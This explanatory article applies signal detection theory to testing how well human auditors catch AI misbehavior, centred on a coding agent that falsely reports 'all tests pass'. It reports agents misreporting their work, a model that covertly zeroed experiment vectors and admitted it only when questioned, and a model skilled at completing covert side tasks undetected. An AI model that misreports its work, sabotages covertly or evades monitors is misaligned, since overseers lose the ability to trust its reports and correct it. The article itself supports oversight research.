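# How Task Format Changes Measured Human Ability to Catch AI Misbehavior

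## The four formats and how detection is scored

In practice, human oversight of an AI system means that a person looks at its output and decides whether something is wrong with it. Researchers test how well people do this by showing them outputs they already know to be good or bad and recording the answers. They can ask people to pick the bad output from a set, judge whether a single output is bad, rate how suspicious it seems, or report whatever looks wrong. The same person can do well in one format and badly in another. Psychologists encountered this problem long before anyone tested AI systems, in studies of faint tones, remembered words and police lineups, and they developed most of the tools for dealing with it.

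### One case in four formats

For example, an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own, might write a short report for the developer after each job, always including the line "all tests pass". In some jobs the agent ran the tests and they passed, but in others it never ran them, so the line is false. An auditor, the person who judges the AI's work, receives the report and the changed code. The testers keep the full log of commands, so they know whether the line is true in each report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions, uses the same check in its grading rubric, which treats a claim that tests pass as unsupported if the log contains no test run.

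The auditor has to work from clues. A false report may not say how many tests were run, or the code may contain a bug that the existing tests would have caught. But honest reports can also be vague, and invented ones can be detailed.

Real coding agents sometimes misreport their own work. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have finished very hard or impossible tasks, including a change to code that did not exist. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 logged sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its work, for example by claiming that tests had passed when they had not. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as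 the overall rate of objections fell.

In the yes/no format, the auditor sees one report and judges whether its claim about the tests is false. False reports are called targets and honest ones are called non-targets. The auditor does not know which kind each report is, and can answer "no" every time.

In forced choice, the auditor sees several reports, knows that exactly one is false, and must pick it. A guess succeeds half the time with two reports (paired forced choice) and a fifth of the time with five.

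In the rating format, participants again see one report at a time, but they answer on a scale, for example from 1 (the tests certainly ran) to 6 (they certainly did not).

In free report, the auditor gets the report and the code with an instruction that doesn't mention tests, such as "review this work and note any problems". The auditor may note only an unrelated problem, such as a badly named variable, so the testers have to decide whether anything in the notes counts as catching the false claim. The developers whom Tang and colleagues studied were in roughly this position, since nobody had asked them to look for false reports. The logs therefore contain what developers noticed and remarked on. The study excludes, by design, false reports that developers didn't remark on, and the number of these is unknown.

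Suppose a false report strikes an auditor as only slightly off. If it appears next to an honest report that reads better, the auditor picks it as the false one, and the answer scores as correct. If it appears alone with a yes/no question, it does not seem bad enough to justify an accusation, so the auditor answers "no" and misses it. On the six-point scale, the auditor gives it a 4. In free report, the auditor writes nothing about it and may never have paused at the line about tests.

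### What counts as misbehavior

Besides false reports, misbehavior includes sabotage and hidden aims. Anthropic, in work on AI agents inside an AI laboratory, describes covert sabotage as a model secretly changing the work when it could have refused or raised the matter with someone. In one of Anthropic's test runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the vectors that an experiment needed with zeros, let the run look successful, and disclosed what it had done only after direct questions. Several other models interfered with the work without authorization but disclosed it, which leaves an auditor much less to find. A system with a hidden aim pursues a goal that it does not reveal. The auditor may have to judge the whole system, and may have to question it at length before reaching a verdict.

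All of these differ from an honest error. An agent that ran the tests and misread the summary has also written a false line, but it based that line on real output. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses this distinction to determine which cases are severe. A wrong inference from an exit code or a partial output counts as a mistake, while a result with no source anywhere in the log counts as a fabrication. Under the same rubric, an agent has oversold its work if a reasonable user would come away with a false picture, regardless of the agent's intent.

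There are good reasons to leave intent out. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in 48.17% of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found no clear case of an agent stating in its reasoning that it would lie and then lying, among 16 models that worked for dozens to hundreds of hours in the AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents. It also found self-serving falsehoods that people would blame a human for, whatever the intent.

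Testers have to decide what counts as a target before they score anything. If they count only fabrications, an auditor who flags a report in which the agent misread the test summary is marked as raising a false alarm, even though the report is wrong. In the running case, a report is a target if the agent wrote that the tests passed but never ran them.

Misbehavior can also be harder to catch than honest error, because honest errors aren't selected for their ability to escape notice. A misbehaving model may produce exactly the output an honest one would have, apart from the misbehavior itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An auditor's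 score therefore depends on the particular targets, and it can fall because the targets got better at avoiding detection, even if the auditor's ability hasn't changed.

### Four outcomes and one misleading percentage

When an auditor gives a verdict on a single report, four things can happen.

| | Tests never ran (target) | Tests ran (non-target) |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags the report | Hit | False alarm |
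| Auditor passes the report | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of targets that the auditor flags, and the miss rate is the share the auditor does not flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the auditor flags. In a yes/no test, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together describe performance completely, while the percentage of correct answers does not.

Suppose two auditors each read the same 200 reports, of which 100 are false. Auditor A catches 69 of the false reports and wrongly flags 31 honest ones. Auditor B catches 40 and wrongly flags only 2. Both are right on 138 of the 200 reports, or 69%. However, a company that relies on A will spend time investigating 31 honest reports, while one that relies on B will miss 60 false ones.

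According to a University of Birmingham handout on detection experiments, the proportion correct with equal numbers of targets and non-targets is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. A and B both score 69% because H − F is 0.38 for each (0.69 − 0.31 for A and 0.40 − 0.02 for B). Any other pair of rates with that difference would also give 69%.

### Two bell curves and a cutoff

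Signal detection theory separates the factors that the percentage combines. Radar researchers developed much of its early mathematics, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s to study how people detect weak signals. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists uses including recognition memory, medical diagnosis, factory inspection and jury verdicts.

The theory assumes that each report gives the auditor some amount of evidence that the tests never ran, which can be placed on a line from "looks fine" to "looks invented". Most honest reports look fine and a few look odd, and their positions form a bell curve. False reports form a second bell curve closer to "looks invented". The curves overlap because some honest reports look worse than some false ones. The auditor picks a cutoff on the line, flags every report beyond it and passes the rest. The hit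 rate is the share of false reports beyond the cutoff, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest reports beyond it.

The theory separates sensitivity, which is the distance between the curves, from the criterion, which is the position of the cutoff. Moving the cutoff towards the suspicious end reduces both hits and false alarms. Increasing hits while reducing false alarms requires curves that overlap less.

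The formulas use the z-score, which turns a proportion into a distance. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, z(p) is the point that has a proportion p of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the auditor cannot tell false reports from honest ones. The second, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the neutral point, where the curves cross. A positive c means the auditor demands more evidence before flagging and so flags fewer reports; a negative c means the opposite.

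For auditor A, d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and c is 0, which means the cutoff is neutral. An auditor with these values is right about 69% of the time. The table adds an auditor C, who has the same d′ as A but requires stronger evidence before flagging a report.

| Auditor | Hits per 100 targets | False alarms per 100 non-targets | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
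| B | 40 | 2 | 69% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 31 | 7 | 62% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A and B have the same percentage correct, and C's is lower. A and C have the same sensitivity, and B's is much higher. B would be right about 82% of the time with a neutral cutoff. A looks best by a wide margin on hit rate alone, which is the figure a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) is most likely to quote.

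These calculations assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ depends on the cutoff if either assumption fails, and that both assumptions can be checked with ratings but not with a yes/no test. Equal width is the more doubtful assumption. It could easily fail in the running example, since some false reports may be crude and others careful, which would make their curve wider.

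Small tests bring a second difficulty. If an auditor catches all of the targets that the testers planted, the hit rate is 1 and its z-score is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of targets and of non-targets, before computing the rates. With this correction, a perfect score gives a d′ of about 3.4 on 10 targets and 10 non-targets and about 5.2 on 100 of each, a difference due entirely to the size of the test.

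### ROC curves, AUC and prevalence

An auditor with a fixed sensitivity can produce a different pair of hit and false-alarm rates at each cutoff. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff moves from strict to lax gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Auditors A and C are at different points on the same curve, while Auditor B is on a higher one.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number that does not depend on any single cutoff. It is 0.5 for an auditor at chance and 1 for a perfect one. Under the equal-width assumption, it is about 0.76 for A and C and about 0.90 for B. AUC also equals the probability that a random target looks more suspicious than a random non-target, which connects it to forced choice.

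Prevalence is the share of items that are targets. Tests often set it at half, but it is usually much lower in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, where an agent presents its work as more complete or better checked than it is, in 1.8% of sessions. If false test reports were that common, 1,000 reports would include 18 targets. Auditor A would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 300 honest reports, so roughly one flag in 25 would be correct. Someone who never flagged anything would be correct 98.2% of the time. The formulas for d′ and c treat targets and non-targets separately, so they do not depend on prevalence. Experiments are needed to find out whether auditors behave the same way when targets are rare.

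Prevalence is also easy to confuse with the share of items flagged. During the training of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for episodes in which the model's final account of its work contradicted what it had done. In the environments used for comparison with earlier models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes. Anthropic deliberately set a high criterion, building the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. With almost no false alarms, the flagged share is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the hit rate, so 0.18% is better read as a minimum for the prevalence. If the classifier caught half of the false accounts, for example, the prevalence would be about 0.36%.

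### Caution as a nuisance or as part of the ability

Signal detection theory lets testers compute sensitivity and criterion separately. The formats reflect different views about which of the two a test of oversight should report.

One position treats the criterion as a nuisance, much as a researcher who studies hearing wants to measure what listeners can hear, not how reluctant they are to report a faint tone. An auditor's reluctance to accuse may likewise depend on the instructions and the consequences of a false alarm, both of which an employer can change. In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to find that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that different criteria were part of the reason, and that radiologists were later instructed to go through all images with a lax criterion and then re-examine the positive ones with a strict criterion.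 On this view, if instructions can change the criterion that easily, researchers should measure sensitivity instead.

The opposing position is that a score should include the auditor's cutoff, because deciding when a suspicion is strong enough to act on is a large part of an auditor's job. A false report gets through whether the auditor saw nothing wrong or had a suspicion and kept quiet. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov attribute the decline mostly to a change in the cutoff. If the score left the cutoff out, those inspectors would rate about as highly at the end of the shift as at the start, even though they were missing more faulty items. Jurors also demand more evidence when the penalty is severe, and an auditor whose flag would halt a product release may well do the same.

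An auditor's caution affects scores from yes/no verdicts and free report, but not from forced choice. Ratings provide enough information to compute a score with or without that effect. Much of the disagreement over formats is therefore about whether caution is part of the ability the test is supposed to measure or should be removed from the score.

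## The case for forced choice

Forced choice removes caution from the score because the auditor must pick one report from each pair, however faint the suspicion. Being reluctant or eager to accuse therefore neither helps nor hurts an auditor's score. The testers also know what score to expect from guessing. In a yes/no test, an auditor who passes every report has a hit rate of zero, and the testers can't tell whether that auditor saw nothing wrong or had suspicions but didn't act on them.

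### How forced choice replaced "yes, I see it"

The argument comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. Researchers wanted to measure thresholds, such as the dimmest light a person can see. If they showed lights of varying brightness and asked each time whether the person saw one, the answers depended on willingness to say "yes" as well as on eyesight. A person may honestly answer "no" on every trial with an extremely dim light, yet name its position correctly far more often than chance when made to choose between the top and the bottom of the display.

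In the early 1950s, Blackwell's *Studies of psychophysical methods for measuring visual thresholds* compared procedures to find one that was reliable and unaffected by anything irrelevant to vision. Blackwell recommended forced choice over the usual yes-or-no reports. He also advised experimenters to present the light in one of several time intervals rather than one of several places, and to group lights of the same brightness together. In a typical experiment, the light appeared in one of four intervals, and the observer had to name an interval even if the choice felt like a guess. After 50 trials at each of several contrasts, the experimenters could plot how the share of correct answers rose with contrast from 25%, the guessing rate, towards 100%.

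In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) analyzed the information that reaches the brain's visual centers and the decisions an observer can base on it. From this theory they derived the form that yes/no data and forced-choice data should each take, so researchers could use a score in one format to predict the score in the other.

An older rival to signal detection theory held that a light either crosses the observer's threshold or leaves no trace, so every wrong answer is a blind guess. Swets and colleagues tested this by asking observers for a second choice among four intervals. If observers had no information left after a wrong first choice, their second choice would be right one time in three. The second choices beat chance, as signal detection theory predicts, according to *Contrast discrimination*, a later study of visual signals. But the simplest version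 of signal detection theory, in which the two bell curves are equally wide, did not fit the data. Swets and colleagues had to assume that stronger signals also produce more variable sensations.

Green and Swets set out the full theory in a textbook in 1966, and forced choice became the preferred method in much of sensory research. *Are you sure?*, a study of vision testing, calls it the "gold standard" for measuring thresholds accurately. Landy writes in *Signal Detection Theory* that psychophysicists often call the two-alternative task "bias-free", since every trial contains a signal and participants have no "yes" response to favour.

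### Why the same auditor scores higher with pairs

Let honest reports have a mean of 0 on the auditor's evidence scale and false reports a mean of d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. Given one of each, the auditor picks the report with the larger value as the false one. The auditor's accuracy follows in four steps.

1. The auditor is right whenever the false report's value minus the honest report's value is above zero.
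2. The mean of that difference is d′ − 0, or d′.
3. The variances of two independent values add up, even when one value is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
4. The difference also follows a bell curve. Zero lies d′/√2 standard deviations below its mean, so the share of differences above zero is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

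accuracy in pairs = Φ(d′/√2)

With a d′ of 1, this gives Φ(0.71), or 76%. In a yes/no test with a neutral cutoff, the same auditor gets Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.5), or 69%. A yes/no auditor compares one noisy value with a fixed cutoff, which is half of d′ away from the average false report. In a pair, the auditor compares the false report with an honest one that is on average a full d′ away. Accuracy rises because the distance doubles while the noise grows only by a factor of √2. Landy states the same result as a ratio, with d′ in forced choice √2 times as large as in the yes/no task.

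Testers can convert proportion correct back to d′ with d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct). If they compare raw percentages instead, they may conclude that auditors became better at catching false reports, although the auditors' ability has not changed.

The conversion also allows a fairer comparison of Auditors A, B and C, whose percentages in the yes/no test were misleading. The theory predicts that, in pairs, A will score 76%, B 90% and C 76%. B's greater sensitivity shows in the percentage, and C's caution no longer lowers C's score. For a psychophysicist, this is the main reason to use the format.

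### The area theorem

A's predicted accuracy in pairs, 76%, equals the area under A's ROC curve, 0.76. Green proved in 1964 that the two are always equal for an unbiased observer, and researchers call this the area theorem.

For example, suppose two false reports strike an auditor as 6 and 3 on a scale of suspicion, and four honest reports as 5, 4, 2 and 1. There are eight ways to pair a false report with an honest one. The false report at 6 seems more suspicious than all four honest reports, and the one at 3 seems more suspicious than two of them, so the auditor chooses correctly in six of the eight pairs, or 75%.

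The ROC curve for these six reports comes from lowering the cutoff one report at a time. Flagging the report at 6 brings the hit rate to 0.5 with no false alarms. The next two reports, at 5 and 4, are honest, so the false-alarm rate rises to 0.5 and the hit rate doesn't change. The false report at 3 then raises the hit rate to 1, and the last two honest reports raise the false-alarm rate to 1. The area under the curve is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, which is also 0.75.

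Landy proves the general case by cutting the area under the curve into thin horizontal strips. Each strip's height is the share of false reports whose evidence lies close to a given value. Its length, from the curve to the right-hand edge, is the share of honest reports below that value. The product of height and length is the probability of drawing such a false report and pairing it with an honest one that looks less suspicious. The sum over all the strips is the probability of a correct choice.

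The percentage correct in pairs equals the AUC whether or not the distributions are bell curves of equal width, so it has a clear meaning even where d′ depends on the cutoff. The theorem does assume that the auditor reads each report in a pair as if it were alone, and then picks the more suspicious one.

### More than two reports

With more than two reports, the auditor is right only if the false report looks worse than every honest one. Suppose the false report has evidence x. A single honest report falls below x with probability Φ(x), and all m − 1 honest reports do so with probability Φ(x) multiplied by itself m − 1 times. Averaging over the values that x can take gives

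accuracy with m reports = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(m−1) dx

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and the integral runs over all values of x. For m = 2 the formula reduces to Φ(d′/√2). It treats the reports as independent sources of evidence. Swensson and Judy (1981) describe a similar model for an observer who searches an image for a target in one of m places, with a separate uncorrelated value for each place. Independence is a reasonable assumption for patches of an image. It is less safe for four long reports that a tired auditor reads in a row.

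| d′ | Yes/no, neutral cutoff | Pick from two | Pick from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 82% |

An auditor with a d′ of 1 thus scores 69%, 76% or 55%, depending only on the format. The 55% is more than twice the guessing rate of 25%, though it is the lowest of the three scores. An auditor who wrongly picks an honest report first still beats guessing on a second try. The formula implies that this auditor's second choice, from the remaining three reports, will be right about 55% of the time, against 33% for a guesser.

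Forced choice always leaves room for lucky guesses, but more alternatives make them rarer. *Two choices good, four choices better* argues that four alternatives are more efficient than two for testing children's depth perception, because with two, a reliable threshold takes many trials and children lose patience. *Are you sure?* estimates that forced choice with pairs needs about twice as many trials as yes/no questions to reach a stable threshold.

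That comparison counts trials, which take seconds in a vision laboratory. An auditor may spend half an hour on one report, so the number of reports matters more. If an auditor has a d′ of 1, testers with 100 reports can estimate it to within about ±0.5 (a 95% interval), whether they arrange the reports as 50 pairs or ask for 100 separate verdicts on equal numbers of targets and non-targets. With 25 sets of four, the uncertainty grows to about ±0.6. Pairs therefore require little or no more reading time than separate verdicts for the same precision, and the advantage of four alternatives may not carry over from testing children's eyesight to reviewing code.

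### Favoring one side

Forced choice stops people from leaning towards "yes", but they can still favor the report on the left or the one they read last. Landy notes that participants often prefer one interval. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, re-analyzed seventeen experiments from three laboratories and found little evidence that the method is unbiased. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) also re-analyzed published data and found that such order effects are strong and widespread. It attributes them to observers who are sometimes undecided and then guess, favoring one of the answers.

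The harm this does depends on where the testers put the false report. Suppose an auditor with a d′ of 1 reads the first report with extra suspicion, worth half a standard deviation. This auditor will be right in about 86% of pairs when the false report comes first and 64% when it comes second. Testers who always put the false report first would record 86% and infer a d′ of 1.5. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* describes the extreme case of this distortion, in which an observer with no sensitivity scores above 50% when the target is in the favored interval.

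The standard reply is to counterbalance, putting the target first in half the pairs and second in the other half, in random order. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure subjective experience, points out that a preference for one interval then can't push the results in a particular direction. In the example, the average is 75%, close to the 76% of an unbiased auditor. *Two choices good, four choices better* likewise describes the effect on thresholds as negligible.

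A stronger preference lowers the balanced average further. If the extra suspicion equals a full standard deviation, the average drops to 71%, which understates the auditor's ability. Testers can correct for this by scoring the two positions separately, adding the z-scores of the two percentages, and dividing by √2. This gives a d′ of 1 in both examples.

Yeshurun and colleagues raise a further problem that counterbalancing doesn't solve. They compared two-interval forced choice with two consecutive yes/no judgments, using the same timing. The results supported neither the assumption that task structure leaves sensitivity unchanged nor the √2 advantage. An observer may, for example, attend less well to the second interval or forget part of the first. An auditor reading two long reports could easily do either. The 76% is therefore what the theory predicts for an auditor who handles both reports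 equally well, and only experiments that run both formats on the same material can show how close real auditors come to it.

### Pairs that give the answer away

Forced choice works well in vision research because the experimenter builds both stimuli. In Landy's example, one image contains a noise pattern and the other contains a noise pattern plus a faint face, so only the face can guide the choice. It is harder to produce two AI outputs that differ only in the misbehavior. If the testers collect false reports from jobs where the agent ran out of time and honest ones from easy jobs, the false reports may come with longer and messier code. An auditor who always picks the messier job will then do well without detecting anything about the tests.

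Even a modest leak inflates scores. If an irrelevant feature reveals the answer in one pair out of five, an auditor who can't tell false reports from honest ones will score 60% instead of 50%, for an apparent d′ of about 0.36. Testers can look for leaks by checking whether a crude rule, such as "pick the shorter report", beats chance on their pairs.

Matching the pair more closely removes these cues but can introduce another. Suppose the testers run the agent twice on the same job and keep one honest report and one false one. The honest report might read "212 tests passed in 40 seconds", and the false one just "all tests pass". The false report's vagueness stands out when the auditor compares the two, but an overseer who receives only one report can't make this comparison. Testers can avoid differences between runs by editing an honest report into a false one, but the edit may leave traces,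 such as a sentence in a different style.

The problem affects yes/no tests too, since an auditor can learn over many trials that messy code tends to go with false reports. Pairs make it worse because the auditor sees the difference on every trial. A high forced-choice score also doesn't show which difference the auditor used.

### Knowing that one report is false

The auditor in a forced-choice test knows that a target is present, which no real overseer knows. Psychophysicists accept this because they want to measure what information the observer has, and a guaranteed signal gives the observer no reason to withhold it. For the same reason, we can't use the score to predict what the auditor would do without the guarantee. Auditor C should pick out the false report in 76 of 100 pairs but flags only 31 of 100 false reports seen alone. In ordinary review, C would therefore miss at least 45 of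 the false reports that C can pick out of a pair.

The guarantee also allows the auditor to find the false report by elimination. If one report quotes test output in convincing detail, the auditor can clear it and choose the other, even if nothing about the other looked wrong. Under the theory, this is a legitimate use of the evidence, and it explains part of the rise in accuracy from 69% to 76%. But elimination works only because one of the two reports must be false. Debate experiments offer a similar guarantee, since the judge chooses between two answers knowing that one is correct.

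In real work, the guarantee that one of the two reports is false would usually be wrong. If reports were false at the 1.8% rate of severe overselling in the coding sessions described earlier, two reports drawn at random would both be honest about 96% of the time. An auditor who had to accuse one of them would make a false accusation in nearly every pair, and an employer could not see this from a forced-choice score because it includes no false-alarm rate.

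Some oversight work, however, consists of comparison. A team that can rerun the tests for only one report in ten has to decide which reports look worst, but it doesn't need to decide whether any is bad enough to justify an accusation. Accuracy in pairs directly measures how well an auditor can rank reports this way.

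## The case for yes/no verdicts

Ranking helps a team decide where to look first, but most oversight ends with a decision about a single item. A developer merges the agent's work or sends it back, without an honest report to compare it with. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. They describe error detection as identifying inadequate behavior and deciding whether to override the AI, and they judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

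A yes/no test directly measures the decision to approve or override. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which both the overseer's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones and their cutoff for calling an output bad matter. On this view, the cutoff affects how well oversight protects people from the system, so a score that leaves it out can badly overstate the protection.

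### A capable auditor who misses 85%

If an auditor has a d′ of 1 and their employer tolerates false accusations against only 2% of honest reports, the auditor will catch about 15% of false reports and miss the other 85%. The z-score of the 2% false-alarm rate is about −2.05, and adding d′ gives −1.05, which is the z-score of a 15% hit rate.

The same auditor's 76% in forced choice is about five times the share of false reports that the company would actually stop.

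A defender of forced choice might suggest that the company tell the auditor to be less cautious. With a neutral cutoff, this auditor would catch 69% of the false reports but also accuse 31% of the honest ones. If the company can't accept that many false accusations, this auditor can catch at most 15% of the false reports.

### Where the cutoff should be

A low hit rate can result from using the best available cutoff, rather than from timidity. In 1954, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out a rule for choosing that cutoff. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, recommend the rule for every kind of diagnosis, from cancer screening to aircraft inspection.

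The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often evidence of a given strength comes from a false report than from an honest one. Multiplying this ratio by the odds that any report is false gives the odds that this particular report is false. The auditor should flag it if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the cutoff:

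likelihood ratio at the cutoff = (share of honest reports ÷ share of false reports) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here each cost is the difference between getting that kind of report wrong and getting it right, so it includes any benefit lost because of the error.

Suppose 5% of reports are false and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The odds against a report being false are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The auditor should therefore flag a report only if its evidence is at least 19 ÷ 4 = 4.75 times as likely to come from a false report as from an honest one, which means the report has at least a 20% chance of being false.

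*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) finds this point on the evidence line by dividing the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio by d′. For an auditor with a d′ of 1, this gives c = ln(4.75)/1, or about 1.56. At that point, the false-alarm rate is 2% and the hit rate is 15%, as in the example above.

If a false alarm costs one unit, this auditor's errors on 1,000 reports cost the employer about 190 units with the strict cutoff. A neutral cutoff would cost about 355, because the auditor would wrongly flag 293 honest reports. Approving every report unread would cost only 200, so an auditor with a d′ of 1 adds very little under these conditions, even with the best possible cutoff.

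The best cutoff changes a great deal with the cost of a miss. The table keeps the same auditor and the same 5% prevalence.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio at the best cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.75 | 15% | 2% |
| 19 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 98% | 88% |

The best cutoff also depends on the auditor's sensitivity. If d′ is 2 and a miss counts as much as four false alarms, the best cutoff gives 59% hits and 4% false alarms, and the weighted errors total about 118 units. A cutoff that gave that auditor a 15% hit rate would be far too cautious.

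In practice, organizations often keep a cutoff out of habit. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers had set the cutoffs for screening donated blood. The cutoffs stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, where a false alarm does much more harm than wasting a pint of blood. They also stayed the same across groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. If each kind of error did the same harm in every group, the best cutoff, expressed as a likelihood ratio, would fall from about 3,000 in the lowest-rate group to nearly 1 in the highest.

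Setting a threshold by this rule requires knowing the base rate, as Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out, and for AI misbehavior the base rate is usually a guess. If 1% of reports in the example were false instead of 5%, the best cutoff would be so strict that the auditor would catch about 0.3% of the false reports. An employer who doesn't know which figure is right can still make false alarms less disruptive. If a flag triggers an automatic rerun of the tests instead of blocking the work, the auditor can reasonably flag many more reports.

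### What moves the cutoff

Three studies from 2026 show that the cutoff can easily move while other measures of performance barely change or even improve. None tested people's ability to catch AI misbehavior, so they are evidence about how verdicts work in general.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations from GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendations, another also saw explanations, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence without a recommendation.

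The baseline criterion for saying that the theme was present was 1.16, and the recommendations lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but the same criterion as everyone else.

For an auditor with a d′ of 1, lowering the criterion from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise hits from 25% to 37% and false alarms from 5% to 9%, while the predicted score in pairs would remain 76%. But each participant judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, so the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity. A "yes" also meant accepting a theme rather than accusing an AI system, so the result doesn't show whether AI advice would make auditors accuse more or less often.

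Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a much larger shift, but in AI overseers. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or violated exactly one. The models also saw customer reviews, and when there was a violation, one of the reviews always exposed it. Some recommendations came with a trace, an account of the steps the recommending assistant had supposedly taken. The traces ranged from a short summary to a long walkthrough in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement at issue.

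Across 4,551 accept/reject verdicts, the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, the share of good recommendations the models wrongly rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the longest trace. In the most susceptible model, Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b, it rose from 58% to 96%. It rose much less in two Claude models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

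Some of this suspicion was reasonable, since a model can't check a recommendation if it's unclear which restaurant a complaint is about. This was the stated reason for about 60% of the wrongful rejections in this condition. Labeling the reviews by restaurant eliminated the problem, but qwen3-next-80b's wrongful rejection rate still rose from 25% without a trace to 65% with the longest trace.

The hit rate alone would not have revealed the problem, and forced choice probably wouldn't have either. The pooled d′ was 2.4 without a trace and 2.7 with the longest, which predicts forced-choice accuracy of about 96% and 97%. These d′ values are imprecise because the hit rates were so close to 100%, but they show no sign of declining ability. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, detailed traces are worth having only if a miss is at least about 15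 times as bad as a false alarm. If 5% of the recommendations were bad, the figure would be about 285.

The order of work can also matter. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared two ways of combining people with AI, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's answer and accepts or rejects it. In the alternative, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Berger and colleagues simulated the alternative by combining judgments that people had made without AI advice, and found it 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than the usual arrangement.

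An overseer is trying to catch the AI's wrong answers, and the two arrangements handled these very differently when the first person disagreed with the AI.

| Who decides after a disagreement | Wrong AI answers rejected | Correct AI answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's answer | 80% | 66% |
| A second person, judging independently | 47% | 29% |

These rates imply a d′ of about 0.43 for the first arrangement and 0.48 for the second. The values are rough because the rates are averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that people in the second arrangement were hardly better at telling wrong AI answers from correct ones. The main difference was in the criterion. People who had already formed an opinion tended to reject AI answers that contradicted it, so they caught more of the AI's errors.

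The independent arrangement was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Per 100 cases, it produced about eight more correct decisions where the AI was right and about three fewer where the AI was wrong. If accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the independent arrangement is the worse safeguard despite its higher accuracy.

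### One test gives one point

The main statistical objection to yes/no tests is that each yields only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, which mark a single point on an ROC graph. Many curves can pass through that point. If one group of auditors has both a higher hit rate and a higher false-alarm rate than another, the test alone can't show which group is better at telling false reports from honest ones.

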